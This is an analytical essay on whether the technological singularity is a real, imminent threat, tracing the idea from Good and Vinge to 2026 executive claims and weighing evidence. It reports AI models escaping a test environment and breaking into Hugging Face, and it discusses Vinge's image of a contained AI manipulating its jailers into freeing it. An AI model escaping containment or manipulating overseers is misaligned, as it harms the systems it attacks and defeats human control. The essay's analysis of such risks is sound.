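# The technological singularity: can evidence tell a real and imminent threat from science fiction?

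## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which people can no longer predict or control the change driven by artificial intelligence (AI). Most versions of the idea rest on a feedback loop in which machines become good enough at designing machines to build better successors, which do the same at a rising pace until machine abilities far exceed any person's. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. For decades, mostly mathematicians, futurists and novelists took up the idea. In 2026 the heads of several large AI companies began to describe the singularity as already under way, while others in and around the industry said it was a story.

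### The declarations of 2026

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026. He expected the result to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) also reported that, days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a closed environment during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

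Altman had been moving towards the claim for eighteen months. In January 2025 he posted that the world was "near the singularity; unclear which side". In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. But he also said on the podcast that AI had moved along an exponential curve and that no single moment stood out as the tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*.

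Earlier, on 31 January, Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" about Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another, as Fortune (2026) reported. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, put it more carefully when he closed Google's developer conference on 19 May with "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that his side had debated the line "back and forth". In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he described the foothills as something people would recognise ten years on. In October Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun in 2026.

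Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the news site Axios, "It is made up that there's going to be a singularity" (quoted at length in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*). Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) appeared on 23 July, two days before the podcast, although press round-ups have since placed his remark among the replies to Altman. Huang was making a broader argument that policymakers should stop acting on "science fiction" fears of extinction and mass unemployment. Because Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose warnings he was dismissing, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, neither man's confidence counts for much on its own.

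The more useful objection came from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that so far as he knows none of the executives "has actually defined what they mean". He then tries out several definitions and finds that the world of 2026 meets none of them. People can still switch the systems off, and nobody has merged with AI through a brain implant. By his count, current AI could do no more than two of ten expert-level tasks taken from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. These tests vary in quality. Marcus counted the tasks himself, and he has a stake in the bet. On control, he argues that a human at OpenAI launched the Hugging Face test and that ordinary safeguards would have stopped the break-in. That is a fair point about that episode, but he also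 grants that "we do have poorly controlled AI".

His complaint about definitions holds up better, and the news coverage supports it. Altman didn't define the singularity, so reporters supplied their own definitions, which differ. ABC News defines it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defines it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with that improvement, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines it as the point at which they can no longer predict it. AI could meet the ABC News definition years before it met the other two, or without ever meeting them.

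Even with an agreed definition, the sense of living through the moment would be weak evidence. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. So a chief executive who feels that this is the decisive period would have felt the same at any other time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, made a related point by comparing the singularity to a black hole, where a traveller who falls past the event horizon notices nothing special. This counts against Altman, but also against anyone who concludes that nothing has happened because daily life looks ordinary.

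### Three terms the dispute depends on

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. An AGI could, for example, keep a firm's accounts, draft a contract and learn an unfamiliar card game from its rules, each about as well as a competent adult. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not an AGI because it could only play chess.

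*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. For example, a single system would outclass the leading mathematician, the leading chip designer and the leading trial lawyer, each in their own field. In September 2026 Huang, who had called the singularity made up, told a conference in Los Angeles that superintelligence had already arrived if one judges task by task, citing driving and protein analysis. Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*, a Vietnamese report of the event, notes that this departs from the usual meaning. The difference is large, because by a task-by-task standard the chess computer Deep Blue was superintelligent in 1997.

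*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI helps make more capable AI, even if the gains don't grow from round to round and people still take part. In this broad sense it clearly exists. For example, the newsletter Telling the Future cites Anthropic's report that the company's own models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, accepted in comments to Live Science that such improvement happens but found it unremarkable, because people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and programmers have used software to improve software for as long as they have had compilers. He denied that any of this amounts to a runaway process. University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a system must upgrade itself, and says that AI cannot yet make itself smarter at all.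 This is compatible with Crowcroft's view, since he is talking about engineers who build the next system with AI's help.

### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's forecast

The word "singularity" entered the subject in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which he said seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". Later writers treat this as the founding statement, though it is only one second-hand sentence about technology in general and does not mention thinking machines.

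I. J. Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

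Vernor Vinge combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. He had used "singularity" in a 1983 magazine piece, comparing the coming transition to the knotted space-time inside a black hole. In 1993 he set out the full case in an essay for a NASA symposium, "The Coming Technological Singularity", predicting the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. He added to Good's argument a reason why nobody could predict what came next. Forecasts about society rely on models of how people of roughly human intelligence behave, and those models no longer apply once the most capable actors are much cleverer than the forecaster. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from a computer in a laboratory, but it might also emerge from networks or from people enhancing their own minds. The change might take years or only hours, and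 it might end in human extinction or in a world under "benevolent gods".

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the idea and changed it. Kurzweil worked from trends, above all the growth in the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He argued that such trends follow a general law of accelerating returns, and he used them to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel. In his version, people merge with the technology and become the superior intelligence themselves instead of being left behind.

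Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that these accounts share a name but partly conflict. Kurzweil expects today's trends to continue unchanged after superhuman intelligence arrives. If Good is right, the trends should steepen at that point, because the new intelligence would be helping with the design work. If Vinge is right, nobody should be able to predict the trends beyond that point.

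### What careful accounts have in common

The computer scientist Amnon Eden and his colleagues spent several years asking whether the term "singularity" still refers to anything coherent. They ran conference sessions from 2009, then edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a volume in which critics answered each essay. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for policymakers, concludes that careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share three elements, whatever else they disagree about.

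The elements are acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. *Acceleration* is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, which is intelligence for Good, computing power per dollar for Kurzweil, and economic output for some economists. *Discontinuity* is a turning point in history beyond which people cannot foresee events. *Superintelligence*, as Eden uses it here, is intelligence so far above the human range that measures such as IQ become meaningless, and it may belong to machines or altered humans. Eden traces the singularity metaphor to black holes rather than to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. A person can therefore believe in the singularity without accepting the separate, more demanding idea of singular growth, in which a modeled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

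The definition does exclude some thinkers. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and that superintelligence may emerge as the next evolutionary step, but he sees no reason to think this step more important than the earlier ones, from galaxies to life to culture. Eden counts him as a critic because he rejects discontinuity.

Altman is harder to classify. He sounds like Chaisson when he asserts acceleration and says there was no tipping point, but not when he says that humanity has passed the event horizon. Eden's definition doesn't resolve this, because he lets the discontinuity last anything from a few hours to several decades, and a turning point that takes decades is difficult to tell apart from plain fast change. There is also some circularity, because Eden decides which accounts are careful enough to count. His three elements are best read as a good summary of the literature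 that he edited.

He also draws a more useful distinction between two meanings of "the singularity". In the machine version, artificial minds overtake people. In the human version, people raise their own intelligence by merging with technology. Writers usually present the first as a danger and the second as an escape from disease, ageing and want. Evidence about one has little bearing on the other. Marcus's observation that nobody has merged with AI through a brain implant is a good reply to Kurzweil, but it doesn't answer Altman, who was talking about machines. Crowcroft suspects that the industry confuses the two on purpose.

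### Why people call it science fiction

Vinge was both a computer scientist at San Diego State University and a well-known science fiction writer, who later won Hugo awards. In his novella *True Names* (1981), a government security program left running by accident grows into a mind. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people outlive the disappearance of everyone else, possibly in a singularity. He also drew on fiction in his NASA essay. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* (about 2014) notes that the essay cites a short story by Greg Bear to illustrate a transformation that takes hours.

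The article then concludes that a science fiction writer proposed the theory, that its imagery comes from science fiction, and that people in power may ignore it because they recognise it as science fiction. The history is shaky, since Good had published the mechanism almost three decades before the NASA essay, and the article itself credits von Neumann. The argument is weaker still, because if writing fiction disqualified Vinge, it would also disqualify the article's main source against the singularity, Ramez Naam, a technologist who also writes novels about uploading human minds.

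Films did more than novels to get the singularity labelled science fiction. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defence computer exchange data and merge within minutes into a single all-knowing mind. In *The Terminator* (1984), the military system Skynet "got smart" and began killing people. Neither film explains how a machine would come to design a better machine, which is what Good and his successors argue about. Both also feature a machine that hates, an idea most theorists reject. Eden reports that most contributors to his volume who discussed the risks explicitly rejected the robot uprising. They worried about a powerful system that is indifferent to people, and they regarded spontaneous malice as a human trait that film-makers had projected onto software. Eden complains that critics often argue against the film version anyway.

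Eden wanted the debate taken seriously, so we should expect him to separate scholarship firmly from pulp fiction. But whether a scenario resembles a film is a poor guide to whether it can happen. Telling the Future describes a real incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environment and together attacked Hugging Face, and says it "reads like science fiction".

Popular Science made a better objection, which is that leading researchers' earlier forecasts of human-level AI failed. In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who cofounded MIT's AI laboratory, expected machines with general human-level intelligence in three to eight years. Neither happened in the time predicted. These failures count against confident forecasts of a singularity, regardless of Vinge's science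 fiction.

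## What each label asserts and what would count against it

Someone who calls the singularity a real and imminent threat makes four claims: superintelligence is possible, it is near, it will come by runaway growth in which each improvement to AI makes the next one arrive sooner, and it will be dangerous. The only firm link between these claims is that superintelligence can't be near unless it is possible, but people tend to argue as though all four must be true or false together.

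Each claim needs more precise wording before evidence can count for or against it. "Possible" has to mean that people could actually build superintelligence, and "near" needs a date. The claims about runaway growth and danger work best as conditionals: if superintelligence arrived, this is how it would arrive and what it would do. Otherwise, someone who thought superintelligence impossible would have to reject all four claims and couldn't say whether it would be dangerous if it were built.

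Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, think the comparison behind the first claim makes no sense. The Week quotes their view that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. That describes current AI well, but a system that beat the best humans at nearly every cognitive task would be superintelligent even if nobody could put its abilities on one scale.

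### Four meanings of "science fiction"

People use "science fiction" to express at least four objections. Some mean that superintelligent machines are impossible. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this view to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, and reconstructs the argument to say that if intelligence arises only from biological evolution, no machine will ever have it. It adds that even this argument leaves people free to raise their own intelligence with technology. The argument therefore rules out only the machine version of the singularity.

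Others who call the singularity science fiction mean only that it is a long way off. In *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the science writer John Horgan reports that the neuroscientist Wolf Singer called the idea of an "imminent" singularity science fiction. The word "imminent" matters because Christof Koch, another neuroscientist, shared Singer's scepticism, yet he and Giulio Tononi wrote in the same issue that they expect somebody to build a conscious machine eventually.

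Horgan himself complained instead that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Vinge (2010) answered such remarks by saying that religious analogies exist in all directions, because the technology touches the deepest questions about mind. He is right that a resemblance to religion doesn't show whether the idea is true. But a better objection behind Horgan's is that the idea is untestable, because believers never say what would prove them wrong.

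The last meaning is that somebody has mistaken a film plot for a hypothesis. This is a criticism of the person's reasons or mental picture. Someone who fears Skynet may be wrong about Skynet but right that superintelligence is near.

| | Impossible | Far off | Untestable | A film plot mistaken for a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | Contradict | Both can be true | Both can be true | Both can be true |
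| It is near | Contradict | Contradict | Both can be true | Both can be true |
| If it comes, it will come by runaway growth | Both can be true | Both can be true | Both can be true | Both can be true |
| If it comes, it will be dangerous | Both can be true | Both can be true | Both can be true | Both can be true |

Only three of the sixteen pairs contradict each other. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi gives an example of a pair that doesn't. He accepts that full artificial intelligence could be dangerous but dismisses the idea that it will happen. He quotes Stephen Hawking's warning that it could end the human race and says that Hawking is right, but that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. The novelist Bruce Sterling went further in a 2004 talk. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, he treated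 runaway technology both as a genuine threat and as a fantasy that deserved "cruel dismemberment".

A claim in the "untestable" column can be true, but no one has evidence for or against it.

None of the four objections specifically denies runaway growth, although much of the technical dispute is about it. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, describes the singularity as exponential growth taken to its logical conclusion, and calls the story "simple--and wrong". A reader who agreed with him about the growth could still expect superintelligence soon, so "science fiction" is a poor label for doubt about runaway growth alone.

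### Cases that pull the claims apart

Superintelligence could arrive without runaway improvement if AI progressed at a steady rate until, some years from now, it exceeded the best humans at everything. People might then be unable to predict or control what followed. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) argues similarly that cheaper computing might never produce Kurzweil's singularity, but that a few years of economic growth at 70% a year would make most current economic calculations irrelevant. Five years at that rate would multiply output about fourteen times, compared with a 16% increase at 3% a year, roughly the rate Crooked Timber gives for recent decades.

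The economist Noah Smith builds a broader argument on the steady case in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He grants that an intelligence explosion would be a very big deal, but doubts that people should spend so much effort arguing about whether one is coming.

Part of Smith's reasoning concerns policy. He argues that if AI sets off an intelligence explosion once it reaches some level of capability, developers will reach that level. Halving the pace of progress would delay the explosion, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He also expects alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, to fall behind at once.

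Smith also argues that steady progress may matter just as much as an intelligence explosion, and that people may be unable to tell the two apart. He points out that within three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems no mathematician had solved, yet nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. At the present rate, he expects AI to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years. He adds that steady progress in AI could still change the economy suddenly. He cites research on electrification and computerised machinery to argue that once a technology becomes worth adopting, it raises productivity very quickly wherever firms adopt it, and then the gains stop. He calls these bursts "little local Singularities".

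Smith is right that the size of the change doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. His case for arguing less about whether one is coming is weaker, because he also allows that a slowdown might help alignment research catch up if progress is steady and linear. So the value of a slowdown depends on whether an explosion is coming.

A one-time tenfold speed-up in research is harder to classify. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, but the pace then holds steady because each discovery is harder than the last. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. This would not be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because the generation time would shrink once and then stop shrinking. But in the three years a parliament might take to pass a law, research would advance as much as it once did in thirty, so the law would be out of date when it passed. This could well count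 as a singularity if the term means change that outruns prediction or control.

A runaway could also happen without harming anyone, and Altman is predicting something like this. Vinge thought the outcome depended on speed. In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff and found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. Still, speed alone doesn't make a machine hostile or careless, so even a hard takeoff could in principle turn out well. If it did, someone who had predicted it as a threat would have been wrong only about the harm.

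### Earlier ways of dividing the debate

Floridi (2015), in *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L*, sorted participants in the debate into two churches and criticised both. Singularitarians believe in Good's intelligence explosion. "AItheists" believe computers cannot do some particular thing. In a passage that the blog New Savanna (2017) reproduces, Floridi says the two sides disagree about "true AI", meaning machines like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Samantha in *Her*.

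These labels sort people almost entirely by whether they think superintelligence is possible, so Koch, who expects conscious machines but no singularity soon, fits neither. AItheists' claims about what machines cannot do are testable, and they have a bad record. Eden recalls that in the 1970s most experts thought competent play at chess or the quiz game *Jeopardy!* was a long way off, and some argued that AI could never win at them. Computers later beat the champions at both.

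Floridi's position is that AI acts successfully without being intelligent. In his essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* he calls true AI "utterly implausible". He later described singularity scenarios as "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible" in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, while insisting that it is also wrong to deny that AI is a revolution. But his position doesn't rule out Good's loop, which requires only successful AI research. If a machine can act successfully without understanding anything, it might do that research successfully too.

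In an angry reply to Floridi in The Next Web (2016), a critic protests that Hawking, Musk and others who worry about AI are not writing a Hollywood script, but concedes that society "isn't in imminent danger" from evil machines. So Floridi and the critic agree that the threat isn't near. They disagree about whether a remote threat deserves attention, and their factual disagreement is smaller than the insults make it seem.

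Fisher and Severini divide the views more carefully. Their "transformationalists" expect AGI to change society profoundly, and their "skeptics" doubt it. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but use different models. For example, the physicist Theodore Modis argues that the growth Kurzweil calls exponential is the middle of an S-curve, which will flatten. Strong skeptics reject such forecasts altogether or think them a poor use of time. The economist Daron Acemoglu comes close to this position when he declines to estimate AI's effects more than ten years out.

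Unlike the four claims, the strong and weak forms indicate how confident a person is. But Fisher and Severini deliberately leave out whether the change would be good or bad, so their scheme cannot distinguish Altman from someone who expects extinction.

They argue that the dispute depends on three questions whose answers are "not liable to scientific proof": whether non-biological intelligence can exist and be recognised, how far ahead people can sensibly forecast technology, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up. They describe three possible worlds for the last question. In a stagnating world innovations fall behind the bottlenecks, in a steady-state world they keep pace, and in a singularity world they outpace the bottlenecks and make further innovations cheaper.

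Evidence can shift a probability without proving a claim, though, as Fisher and Severini's own examples show. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and projected that it would level off at about 72%. In the United States it now stands at about 92% and is still rising. That should make people somewhat less willing to trust the next curve he fits, although he had offered the figure as a rough one and the error doesn't prove that S-curves are the wrong model for technology as a whole.

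### How far an observation should move anyone

A likelihood ratio puts a number on "somewhat". It measures how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose, with figures invented purely for illustration, that somebody gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that superintelligence is imminent. A laboratory then releases a model that breaks several records. This person would have expected such a release with probability 0.9 if superintelligence were imminent, but also with probability 0.7 if it were not, since new models often break records. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

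(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 24%

If an observation has a probability of 0.9 when a claim is true and 0.7 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and the observation raises a 20% probability that the claim is true to only about 24%. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 4, and the observation raises the 20% to 50%.

| Probability if imminent | Probability if not imminent | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes, if it happens | 20% becomes, if it fails to happen |
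|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 24% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% | 6% |

The last column shows that a record-breaking model would only slightly raise the probability that the singularity is imminent, while a failure to produce one would more than halve it.

Weak evidence can also add up, but only if the pieces are independent. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise a probability of 20% to about 78%. Ten records broken by the same few models because of the same growth in computing power would be much weaker evidence.

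People can agree about what happened and still disagree about the ratio. Jon Crowcroft, the Cambridge professor who denied that there was a runaway, told Live Science that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed incompetence on both sides, because nobody had properly isolated the system under test. If bad isolation lets mediocre systems escape as easily as very capable ones, the break-in has a ratio near 1. Someone who thinks only a very capable system could have managed it will assign a higher ratio.

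Researchers also get these probabilities wrong in advance. In 2008 Koch and Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description. They wrote that no machine came close to passing. AI systems now describe pictures routinely. If unconscious programs can do this, as most people would now say, then passing the test was always weaker evidence of consciousness than Koch and Tononi supposed.

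### An observation against each claim

The claim that superintelligence is possible is the hardest of the four to find evidence against, because a failure to build it may only mean that nobody has found out how. A discovery about the brain could provide such evidence. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness depends on quantum effects that ordinary computers cannot reproduce. But Koch, writing in IEEE Spectrum, found no compelling evidence that brains use such effects, and pointed out that a quantum computer might reproduce them if they do.

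A more practical sign would be AI matching the best people in field after field and then failing to improve further, despite growing resources. That would suggest Acemoglu is right to argue, in a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, that AI which learns from human behaviour will not do better than humans. The evidence so far counts against him in fields where answers are easy to check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, observes that in competitive programming and well-defined mathematics AI went from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. Management and design, where success is hard to measure, remain a fairer test of Acemoglu's view.

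The claim that superintelligence is near fails if the predicted date passes without it. Before then, the claim would be weakened if AI systems' measured ability stopped improving for a long time while developers were still adding money and computing power. If developers had stopped adding them, the lack of improvement might reflect only a shortage of funds.

If AI took over most of the research at the leading laboratories but AI systems kept improving at the same pace as before, that would be strong evidence against runaway growth. Smith, in Noahpinion, treats the underlying dispute as one over whether AI will get better at producing new ideas faster than new ideas get harder to find.

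Testing the danger claim also requires a trend. Good behaviour from today's systems has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because both sides expect people to be able to control weak machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that containment would get harder as machines became more capable. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and eventually gives them "helpful advice" that also sets the prisoner free. If escapes became rarer as systems became more capable, with testers trying just as hard to provoke them, that would count against his argument.

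### Vinge's window

Vinge also gave dates, which is a good answer to the charge that the singularity is untestable. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated that range in 2010, when friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule.

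The forecast is less precise than its dates suggest. Besides AI, Vinge allowed for computer networks that "wake up", biological enhancement, and interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman. He also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test, so on a lenient reading the forecast could have been fulfilled before its period began. His later definition, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), is stricter and requires creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Nobody has built such a creature, judging by Marcus's count of two expert-level tasks out of ten.

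His essay lists symptoms of an approaching singularity. Machines would replace people in higher and higher-level jobs. Ideas would spread faster, although he admitted that this impression might come from his own ageing imagination. The idea of a singularity would become commonplace, but the event that set it off would probably still surprise even the researchers involved. The idea of a singularity is now common enough that chief executives discuss it on podcasts. But hype would also have made it common, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Surprise is no better as a sign, because faulty software also surprises its makers.

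Vinge was more unusual because he described what we would see if the singularity failed to arrive. In his 1993 essay, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. His 2005 notes suggest a law under which the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each equal gain in usefulness requires multiplying hardware power by a fixed factor, such as ten. His 2007 talk describes an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which ageing nerds in old people's homes ask in 2040 where the singularity was. In this scenario, programming remains a job for software engineers, big automation projects collapse, and manufacturers slow down because nobody can make use of better chips.

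At least one of these symptoms looks wrong by 2026. If Anthropic's models really wrote 80% of its new code in May, engineers no longer do all the programming. But Vinge's list mainly contrasts the singularity with stagnation. It does little to distinguish the singularity from what Fisher and Severini call the steady-state world, in which AI improves quickly but never runs away. Evidence of AI progress can make stagnation very unlikely and still leave the relative likelihood of the other two about the same.

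If 2030 ends without superhuman intelligence, Vinge's claim about nearness will have failed, and so will his method, which was "largely" to project the trend in hardware. Other forecasts that use the same method should then lose some credibility, including Kurzweil's date of 2045, though that would still be fifteen years away. The failure would have almost no effect on the other claims, that superintelligence is possible, that it could come by a runaway and that it could be dangerous.

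According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That deadline has passed, and the forecast failed. Its failure is a good reason to distrust projections from coal, but it is very little evidence about machine intelligence. How much a run of such failures should count against today's forecasters depends on how similar their methods are.

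### Whether anyone could recognise it in time

Anil Seth's point about exponential curves leads him to the stronger claim, made to Live Science, that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. Bostrom's black-hole traveller, who notices nothing, suggests that people living through it might not recognise it at all. If Seth and Bostrom are right, looking for evidence beforehand may seem pointless.

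Both arguments work better against feelings than against measurement. A traveller who knew the black hole's mass and the ship's course could calculate when the crossing would come, however ordinary it felt. Bostrom also relies on two observations that people can check today, rather than on feelings. He told Business Insider, as reported by The Week, that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but cannot yet learn continually, so using it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day in the job.

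Seth's argument also depends on the curve being exponential. An exponential curve has a constant doubling time, so every point on it looks like every other. In a runaway, the doubling time gets shorter, so one date really does differ from another, though a short record of data may be too noisy to show it.

The objection matters more if the takeoff is fast. Vinge expected that in a soft takeoff people might argue about when the transition began and ended. They would still have years to react. His hard takeoff is over within days and comes "without obvious precursors", so evidence that arrived during it would be too late to use.

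Someone who expects a hard takeoff of this kind to come without precursors can fairly say that today's calm is not evidence against it. But they cannot also cite the latest model or break-out as evidence that it is close.

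## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good took only a few sentences in 1965 to argue that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, rewrote the argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI beyond human level is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In plain words, the argument runs:

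1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI beyond human level soon after.
3. If there is AI beyond human level, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a ban, or a loss of interest. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

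### Reaching human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be human-level AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

Like Penrose, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer program can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies to both, much as Koch did, that the machine needn't be an ordinary computer. John Searle objected that a perfect simulation might still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

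Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman raised a subtler problem with the argument from evolution. Intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks how likely that was must live somewhere intelligence did evolve, so our own existence is weak evidence of how hard the process was. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role for this reason and relied mainly on brain simulation.

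Some of the best-known critics of the singularity don't dispute that AI could reach human level. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. Both dispute the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow.

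### Going beyond human level

Chalmers supports this step with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce greater intelligence. Brain simulation is also a poor candidate, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since people who had trained a human-level system could probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system further.

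Walsh answers that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. A system that has learned to recognise speech has learned nothing about how to design learning algorithms. Such algorithms often stop improving at a task however much engineers adjust them, and as of 2016 human researchers had made every advance in them. People, he says, also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning.

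This distinction is a good one, but it barely weakens the argument at this step, where people can still do the improving. Walsh himself says that deep learning advanced largely through larger data sets and bigger neural networks, which makes it a fairly clear case of an extendible method. His objection matters more at the next step, where machines have to take over the design work. Even there it is weaker than in 2016, because AI now writes much of the code at one leading laboratory. But writing code to order may not be enough. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction as Walsh and counts improvement as recursive only if it increases the system's capacity to improve.

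Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object on different grounds in their University of Sydney article. A model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. A smarter model needs another training run, with data that people have selected and tens of thousands of specialist chips. Riemer and Peter accept that models help by generating training data and writing code, but they point out that people start every one of these loops. These constraints affect how fast improvement can go, but they don't rule out Chalmers's chain, in which each system designs a successor without having to change itself, just as human researchers build better AI without rewiring their own brains.

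Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point. It is one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and it isn't clear whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest one. Human-level intelligence matters to the argument only because humans are the first designers. Chalmers's chain begins with any system more intelligent than its creator, and he allows that a much weaker system could start the chain if it could improve itself.

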